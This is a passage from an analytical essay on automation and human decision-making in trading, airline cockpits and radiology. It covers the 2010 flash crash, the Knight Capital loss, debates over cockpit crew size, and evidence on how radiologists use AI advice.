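Software was not the only reason for the cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs Fires 30 From Equities Unit* attributes job losses in the mid-2000s to falling commissions and banks' growing interest in more profitable markets, such as high-yield debt. Electronic trading may have helped push commissions down, so the effects of software and falling commissions are hard to separate.

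Trades in which people were more involved made up a larger share of revenue than of the number of trades. MIT Technology Review cites an estimate that electronic trades brought in nearly 45% of revenue from trading ordinary shares. More than half of the revenue still came from the trades with more human involvement, probably because they were larger or harder to arrange.

Chavez attributes automation to digital records rather than speed. Traders who agree on a deal by telephone leave little for a machine to analyse, while a deal made through software leaves data at every step. Immediate currency trades had become almost entirely electronic without a central exchange like the NYSE. Digital records explain how machines learned to do the work, but a bank with good records could still let people decide. Competition over milliseconds made that impractical for ordinary share trades.

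### From single trades to settings

People at trading firms now design strategies, test the software, set limits on what it may buy or lose, watch for faults and decide when to stop it. An investor may still choose to sell a stock, but software then picks the time, place and price of each piece of the sale. People therefore make a much larger share of the decisions if we count investors' orders than if we count the resulting trades.

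A trading algorithm's settings can matter more than any single trade a specialist made. On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling amid worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager's algorithm began selling E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Its instructions tied the pace of selling to trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' machines bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

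By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Orders to buy the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level. The SEC reported that the Dow Jones index was down 3.9% at 2:42, then suddenly dropped another 573 points, or about 5.5%.

The futures market's worst moment came at 2:45:28, when prices fell 12.75 points in about half a second. CME Group, which runs the exchange, found that the last 6 points of the drop took 5 milliseconds, about a fiftieth of the time a person needs to react. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices rose by more than 40 points after trading resumed. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

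The SEC's official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), counted over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices over 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares traded for a penny or less and others for $100,000. Many firms had set their systems to stop after a large price move so that staff could assess the danger. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped together, few serious offers remained, and machines matched orders with placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. The firms had made their reactions more alike, as lenders do when they share an underwriting system. The main indices recovered to end the day about 3% down.

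WatersTechnology concludes that the market needed specialists as traders of last resort. They might have refused to sell a sound company's shares for a penny. But specialists were working in October 1987, when the Dow fell by over 22% in one day, so human market makers do not always prevent a crash.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software installation that began on 27 July. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which the new orders accidentally switched on.

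Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg. When Power Peg ran again, it kept sending orders for customers whose trades were already complete.

| Time on 1 August | What the system did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Began sending 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error | Nobody acted on them before the market opened |
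| 9:30 a.m. | The faulty server began sending repeated orders | Senior staff saw a large position building up |
| Over the next 45 minutes | Sent millions of unwanted orders | Technicians removed the new code from the seven sound servers, which made them faulty too |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Stopped sending the orders | Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted shares |

In 45 minutes, the trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. The mistake cost an average of about $10 million a minute.

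Knight's staff had noticed the problem and had the authority to stop it. But their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits on each account, so staff had to know them already. The technicians also had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. People monitoring a system need time to understand a fault, as pilots do, and Knight's system kept doing damage in the meantime.

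People had much better chances to prevent the loss earlier. A second technician could have checked the servers in the days before 1 August, and the SEC concluded that this simple step could have prevented the loss. The first e-mail still arrived 89 minutes before trading opened. Human checks can be valuable in a fast market if people make them before the machines start trading.

### Limits and pauses

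The SEC had adopted a market-access rule against such failures in November 2010, six months after the crash. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistaken or duplicated. People can take their time choosing the limits, which software then enforces as quickly as orders arrive.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where many of the unwanted shares collected, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with positions totalling more than $6 billion. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it.

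The SEC's market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply with it. In March 2012, Knight Capital's chief executive signed a statement that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice that this fell short of the requirement. People who oversee the controls on an automated system can therefore end up approving them without checking them properly, just as people who review individual cases can.

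Circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price moves, give people time to step in. After the 2010 crash, Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. Regulators soon introduced pauses for individual stocks whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*.

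A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now halts trading across the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m., according to a JD Supra summary prompted by the halt of 9 March 2020. Futures on the index stop at the same thresholds, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, so traders can't move their selling there.

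A 15-minute halt is long enough for people to find out what has happened and change or cancel their orders. The five-second pause in 2010 was far too short for that, yet prices recovered after it. A pause can therefore help by giving buyers time to return, even if nobody makes a considered judgement during it.

### When the floor closed

The NYSE still has human traders on its floor. During the pandemic, it suspended floor trading on 23 March 2020 and continued electronically, which let researchers test whether those traders matter. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared the affected stocks with a control group before and after the closure. In the affected stocks, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, and there were larger pricing errors, which are temporary differences between a stock's price and its underlying value. The errors grew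 by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023).

March 2020 was exceptionally turbulent. The control group accounts for turmoil that affected all stocks equally, but the estimates could still be off if the pandemic disrupted floor-traded stocks more than others. The researchers therefore also studied two partial reopenings of the floor under different conditions, the first on 26 May with limits on the number of traders. The results suggest that traders learn useful things from one another in person. Roesch adds that floor brokers make better trades because clients give them some freedom over how to carry out an order.

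An NYSE study found that floor traders save investors millions of dollars a day, especially at the close. The exchange has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but independent research points in the same direction. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported that the floor's closure caused no significant drop in the NYSE's share of trading. Customers who missed the floor couldn't switch to another, since no other American exchange ran one for stocks, but some trading should still have moved to electronic rivals if the floor had been a major reason for choosing the NYSE. The exchange could do without its floor traders and lose little business, even though prices were measurably better when they were there.

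## Airline cockpits and the shrinking crew

Airliners still carry two pilots, although an autopilot does most of the flying. One reason is that an exchange can halt trading when its machines go wrong, but an aircraft has to keep flying until somebody or something lands it. In the 1940s, a long ocean flight could need five people in the cockpit. Equipment then replaced three of them, one job at a time, while the total number of pilots grew.

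### The radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer

The radio operator exchanged messages with the ground, often in Morse code. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position from its speed, its heading and star sightings, and gave the pilots a course to steer. The flight engineer managed the engines, the fuel and the electrical and hydraulic systems from a separate panel, and might also repair the aircraft at remote stops.

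Airlines stopped carrying radio operators once pilots could talk to controllers directly over long distances. Around 1970, they began replacing navigators with inertial navigation, which tracks an aircraft's position by measuring its accelerations. Flight engineers lasted longest, but their work shrank as aircraft systems began regulating themselves and screens in front of the pilots showed faults. Radio operators and navigators had mostly supplied information, so the pilots continued to choose where to fly. Flight engineers had also made decisions, such as how to respond to a failing pump, and these passed partly to the pilots and partly to software.

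Cockpit crews grew before they shrank. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives a chronology. In 1931 most American passenger aircraft had a single pilot. In 1948, after a series of accidents, regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft above 80,000 pounds, whatever its equipment. They dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to judge each new design by its crew's workload. That year they approved the DC-9, a short-range jet, for two pilots.

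### The 1981 ruling on the third seat

In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approved a larger version of that jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, objected, and President Reagan appointed three experts to review the decision.

The union argued that a third person eased the pilots' workload at busy times, watched for other aircraft and could help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with little to do gets bored and distracts the others. Pilots used to crews of three doubted that two were as safe, while those used to crews of two saw no difference.

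The task force analysed 230 accidents on American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

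Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from Boeing 747s, whose accidents were mainly turbulence injuries. Crews of three had fewer crew-related accidents per hour, but the task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports.

Other evidence was just as mixed. In voluntary incident reports, crews of two strayed from their assigned altitude significantly more often than crews of three. When crews of three had a near-collision and noticed it in time, the third member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, about as expected if all three were equally watchful. But in 12 approaches that ended in accidents, the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation only twice.

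McLucas and colleagues unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, then in development. Their claim that two-person crews were "at least as safe" as three-person crews was stronger than their data allowed, because 74 accidents are too few to rule out a modest difference. Later experience supports their conclusion better, since airlines moved almost entirely to two-pilot aircraft and fatal accidents became much rarer.

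### Fewer people per flight, more flights

In 1980, planes with two-person crews made 42% of scheduled American passenger departures. If all the others carried three, the average crew was 0.42 × 2 + 0.58 × 3 = 2.58 people. It is now 2, excluding relief pilots on long flights, so crew per flight has fallen by 22%. The number of flights grew by much more, based on approximate totals for American airlines.

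| | 1980 | 2019 | 2019 ÷ 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 5.4 million | 9.5 million | 1.76 |
| Crew per flight | 2.58 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Cockpit places to fill (flights × crew) | 13.9 million | 19 million | 1.36 |
| Passengers | 300 million | 925 million | 3.1 |

Removing the third seat would have cut cockpit work by 22% if the number of flights had stayed the same. Because flights increased, airlines instead had about 36% more cockpit places to fill. The growth is somewhat overstated because the later totals include more small regional airlines. Head counts also suggest an increase. The Census Bureau's abstract lists about 69,000 pilots and navigators of all kinds in 1983, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 120,000 pilots in 2019, though the two figures come from different surveys.

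Larger and fuller aircraft saved more pilot labour than automation did. Flights per passenger fell by about 43%, nearly twice the fall in crew per flight. Removing the flight engineer contributed little to the growth in demand for air travel, since a crew's wages are only part of a fare. Deregulation in 1978 and rising incomes probably mattered far more.

How many decisions the two remaining pilots make depends on what counts as a decision. The autopilot makes nearly all the small corrections to the controls, but the pilots choose its settings, decide whether to go around a storm or divert to another airport, and can override it at any moment. The human share of decisions therefore remains high, as long as the pilots are alert and skilled enough to intervene.

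### Why the number stopped at two

European rules require at least two pilots on all commercial turbojets and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Manufacturers must also prove that the crew they propose can handle the workload. Unlike the AI Act's oversight duties for lenders, the two-pilot rule sets a minimum number of people, so an airline that buys better automation can't fly these aircraft with fewer than two pilots until the rule changes.

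Illness is the clearest reason for the rule. The 1981 task force found 59 cases between 1971 and 1980 in which a crew member on an American airliner became incapacitated in flight. None led to a fatal accident, because somebody else could take over. With one pilot and no system able to land the aircraft, many of those flights might have crashed. Pilots also catch each other's mistakes. Failures that take two pilots to handle are rare, but one accident can kill hundreds of people and frighten away many more customers, so airlines have their own reasons to be cautious.

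Unions have delayed cuts in crew size but haven't stopped them. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its Boeing 737 crews from three to two, and the settlement two years later left the crews at two. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 but flew the type with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Union pressure kept the third person there for those 13 years, though regulators had already accepted two.

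Regulators can also require a second pilot again. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio's *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026). Godlewski's *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemption's conditions. A month later the FAA's head supported looking for another legal way to allow single-pilot flights, according to Daleo's *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (2026).

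### Bainbridge's ironies

Requiring people to be in the cockpit doesn't keep them good at a job they seldom do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

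Monitoring an automated system and judging its decisions are both harder than they look. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. And if a computer makes the decisions because it is better at them than people are, a human monitor has no good basis for judging which ones to reject.

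Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. The expert also lacks a feel for the current situation, which operators in manually run plants built up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on people who had learned by working manually, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

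The loss of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 fits this argument closely. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. One pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and neither recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but didn't work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

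The sensors had failed for less than a minute, and holding the aircraft level would probably have been enough. The BEA, France's accident investigator, found in its 2012 final report that the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. It recommended regular exercises in manual flying and in recovering from stalls. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. It also gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, partly because of an American crash in the same year as Flight 447.

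Bainbridge recommended such training but also explained its limits. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so pilots have to learn general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. The accident doesn't show that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, because crashes caused by lost skill have to be weighed against the errors that the autopilot prevents on millions of flights.

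### One pilot awake, one asleep

Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports their argument that some long flights that now need three or four pilots could leave with two, which would ease the pilot shortage. The resting pilot could also sleep in a proper rest area instead of dozing in a cockpit seat. EASA manager Andrea Boiardi called an earlier industry proposal for entirely single-pilot flights by 2030 "absolutely not realistic". Boiardi considered only the most advanced aircraft, such as the Airbus A350, suitable for solo cruising, AviTrader reports.

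Cutting the crew from three pilots to two would save a third of the cockpit labour on a flight, and cutting it from four to two would save half. But Rutten and colleagues expect little economic gain because they assume regulators would leave the limits on pilots' working hours unchanged. Airlines would then pay for new equipment and training without being able to schedule longer flights for two pilots. The disagreement is largely about whether sleep while the other pilot flies the cruise alone would count as enough rest to extend a pilot's working day.

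The study combined a large survey, interviews and research literature with experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the concept it tested, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up and be briefed. Its main objections were these:

- **Waking up.** Sleepers can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The test procedure barred them from acting or deciding for the first 15, but most participants in one experiment found it hard to obey, and several thought it unworkable in a real emergency.
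- **Illness.** A colleague notices that a pilot is incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as reliable, especially when the impairment is partial.
- **Mistakes.** One pilot flying alone picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot came back.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, which is less than the 150 minutes.

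Flight 447 shows how much the first objection could matter. If a pilot had been woken when the emergency began and had to wait 15 minutes, the aircraft would have hit the water more than ten minutes before the wait ended. The accident also weakens the case for a second pilot, because two co-pilots sat side by side and neither corrected the error in time.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that solo cruising is as safe as flying with two pilots, but they did not find it unsafe. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some of the planned systems. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire as well when a solo cruise had been cut short as when it had not, though few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. But the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove the second pilot, which is a large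 part of why airliners still have two.

The unions base their case on the accidents pilots already prevent. An ALPA white paper on the website Cleared to Dream estimates that 99.9994% of some 50 million malfunctions in which pilots intervened ended without an accident, which implies that about 300 did not. The figure shows how valuable pilots are, but not how many of those malfunctions one pilot could have handled alone. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in its campaign *Safety Starts With 2* and warns that cabin and ground staff would be next. The independent study deserves more weight than the claims of either unions or manufacturers, because unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell.

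Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study, EASA said it would focus on introducing advanced "smart cockpit" technology with two pilots still on board. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues. The union has some reason to think so, because years of reliable service with two pilots could give manufacturers the evidence they now lack. In June 2026, EASA extended its work on AI in aviation to advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

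## Radiologists and image-reading AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, American hospitals can't hire enough radiologists, and commentators often cite them as evidence that AI need not put people out of work. Part of the reason is that American public insurance pays for a scan only if a doctor reads it, a requirement similar to the two-pilot rule.

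Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton retreated from his forecast in 2025, saying it was only about image analysis. That narrower forecast has proved more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that by 2019 an algorithm had matched or beaten Stanford Hospital's radiologists at spotting five conditions on chest X-rays. Hinton was wrong to assume that better image reading would make radiologists unnecessary.

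### More radiologists, but not enough

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. That is only a little faster than the population has grown, and demand for radiologists has grown faster than supply. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals can't end the shortage quickly, and following Hinton's advice would have made it worse.

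Some news reports of shortages are about radiologic technologists, who position patients and run the scanners but don't interpret the images. A shortage of technologists therefore doesn't show whether AI can replace radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the number of technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area at about 2,920, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of that size. Their median pay there is about $142,000. Jones and co-author Patrick O'Donnell run training programmes, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage.

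### Narrow tools in a broad job

Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Herpfer argues that when software speeds up image reading and report writing, radiologists spend more time on the rest of the job.

Most AI tools do only part of the work of reading an image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears them for particular findings. In February 2026 it cleared software from Qure.ai for six more findings on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). A radiologist still has to check the same image for everything else, so such a tool may save little time.

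Even fully automating chest X-rays, the most common scan, would free only about 2,000 full-time radiologists. Americans have about 70 million chest X-rays a year, and the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, which adds up to almost 200 million minutes of work. Employers were advertising roughly four times that many jobs in May.

Detection software can also slow radiologists down, because they have to check every finding it flags and decide which are false, according to Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). This checking is part of the verification cost, which is the time and money needed to establish that a machine's output is right.

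However, the tools are becoming broader. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the FDA had cleared one of the first chest X-ray products built from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The product helps find and locate lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities. The FDA has also given a breakthrough device designation to software from the company Aidoc that drafts preliminary reports on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but is not an approval.

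### Demand, liability and payment

Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance, which increases demand for medical care, including scans. AI had little to do with this growth. Falling prices increased demand for cotton cloth, but they don't explain the demand for scans, because radiologists have become more expensive. Growing demand supports radiologists' employment because a doctor still reads nearly every American scan, just as it supported telephone operators' employment while they connected every call.

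The effect of liability on radiologists' jobs is harder to assess. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it is unclear how AI could be held responsible for a missed diagnosis. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue the radiologist. If software signed the report, the patient might sue the hospital or the manufacturer instead, so both may prefer that a doctor sign it. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many jobs liability protects. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability makes radiologists reluctant to rule out a disease on a machine's advice. They found that radiologists lowered their estimates of the chance of disease when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. But the scans came from past patients, so nobody in the experiment risked a lawsuit.

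Device approval also limits what software may do. The FDA has mostly approved AI tools that support a doctor's decision rather than make it. In Europe, companies can sell certified software that reports some normal scans without a radiologist. The technology is much the same in both places, so rules and payment probably explain much of the difference.

American hospitals' most direct reason to keep radiologists is financial. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. If a hospital let software alone report a normal X-ray for one of these patients, it would save a few minutes of a doctor's time but lose the payment, however accurate the software was. But the rule doesn't guarantee a careful reading, because a hurried radiologist could satisfy it by barely checking the software's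 work.

### One reader instead of two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. In one group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, sent it to one or two radiologists based on that score, and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

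AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If every mammogram gets one reading and a fraction d gets a second, then

1 + d = 2 × (1 − 0.44) = 1.12

so about 12% of mammograms had a second reader, assuming that all readings take equal effort. A radiologist still read every mammogram, which means that the labour fell by almost half while the human share of decisions stayed at 100%. Automation can therefore reduce the work without taking any decisions away from people.

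The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years if no other screening follows.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
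| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the first row as a 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded.

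Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers, but that figure probably overstates the benefit. Based on the sensitivity figures, radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 versus 262), yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers over the following two years. Some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, and some might have grown too slowly to cause harm. The safest conclusion is that AI-supported screening was about as good as the standard method or better, and took far less labour. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt it. Breast radiologists are scarce, so the regions may well use the saved time for other patients rather than cut jobs.

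### Why AI's advice didn't help

The MASAI trial mainly used AI to decide how many people should look at a scan. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists make better decisions when they can see an AI's opinion. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with the X-rays, they showed the radiologists the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave the probability of each condition.

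For each patient, the radiologists estimated how likely each condition was and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4% longer. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

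Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both opinions came largely from the same image. The estimated model is roughly

reported odds = (AI evidence)^0.26 × (own odds)^0.88

where the AI evidence is how many times likelier the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. A person who combined the two correctly would have exponents of 1, and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading.

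Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, which is odds of 1. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would triple the odds. But that prediction is based on the same shadow and rates it as less suspicious than the radiologist does, so the correct response might be to cut the odds by a third, to a probability of 40%. The radiologist instead multiplies the odds by 3^0.26, or about 1.33, and arrives at 57%. In the experiment, too, when the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

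The researchers then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate who should decide it. For cloudy areas in the lungs, a common finding, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists did better than the AI on cases where its prediction was uncertain, whereas in the car-loan experiment the software's lead was largest on difficult applications.

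Part of the radiologists' advantage came from seeing the clinical history, whereas CheXpert had only the image. Privacy rules make it difficult to assemble patient histories for training, but newer systems are closing this gap. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts reports from images, earlier scans and clinical context. Nearly half of the radiologists in the experiment did improve with AI advice, and those in the MASAI trial, who saw the AI's marks on the mammograms, found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

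### Scans that no radiologist reads

Some software already reports scans without any radiologist. In 2022, Oxipit's ChestLink became the first such product certified for sale in Europe (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). It signs off chest X-rays it finds normal and sends all others to a radiologist (Sectra, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*). Oxipit estimated that the software could automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily reporting, but this doesn't show how much hospitals have let it automate. Sectra, a medical-imaging company, has since bought Oxipit (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*).

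Breast screening followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that clears some mammograms without a radiologist. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, the software may report only examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. It may not be used for women with symptoms. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review*, adds that Vara has built a second system to monitor the first. Constantin also notes that the company's best-known study tested a different way of using the AI, so it is weak evidence for autonomous use.

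Both products divide the work much as Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector divided loan applications. People still make every decision to call a woman back for more tests, but the software makes some of the decisions to reassure her. If it misses a cancer, the cancer may go unnoticed until her next screening or until she has symptoms. Freddie Mac referred far fewer loans to underwriters as it came to trust its model, and radiologists could likewise end up reading far fewer mammograms, since so few show anything wrong.

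### General-purpose models on difficult scans

ChestLink and Vara's software are specialised. General-purpose models, which can also write essays or computer code, still do worse than radiologists on difficult scans, but they are improving quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 hard cases.

| Test | Radiologists | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| RadLE, September 2025 | 83% correct | GPT-5: about 30% correct |
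| RadLE, late 2025 | 83% correct | Gemini 3.0 Pro: 57% correct |
| RadLE 2.0, 2026 | 988.7 of 2,000 points | Best of 16 models: 758 points |

The GPT-5 figure is the average of its scores of 22% on CT scans, 31% on X-rays and 45% on MRI scans. Within months, Google's Gemini had outscored doctors training as radiologists, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

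RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and a different scoring system, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The best model's score was 77% of the radiologists' score. The models tested included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and newer versions of both have since come out.

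These tests are a poor guide to everyday work because their cases are unusually hard. In RadLE 2.0, the radiologists themselves earned only about half of the points. A model that fails many of these cases might still recognise a normal chest X-ray reliably. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* argues that general-purpose models fail on complex cases because they lack detailed knowledge of radiology. The report comes from a developer of a specialised alternative. Gemini's rapid improvement suggests that the weakness may not last.

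### If a machine did the whole job better

Suppose a system outperformed radiologists at everything, including advising other doctors, choosing the next test and, with the help of robots, carrying out procedures. The narrowness of today's tools would then no longer protect radiologists. Knowing the patient's history would give them no advantage, and growing demand would not help them, because the system could read the extra scans, just as telephone callers dialled the extra calls themselves.

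The rules on liability, device approval and payment would remain at first, because laws don't change just because technology improves. But approval depends largely on evidence, which would favour the machine. Liability could even discourage human involvement. If the system missed fewer cancers than doctors did, a hospital might find it harder to defend a radiologist who wrongly overruled it than one who followed it.

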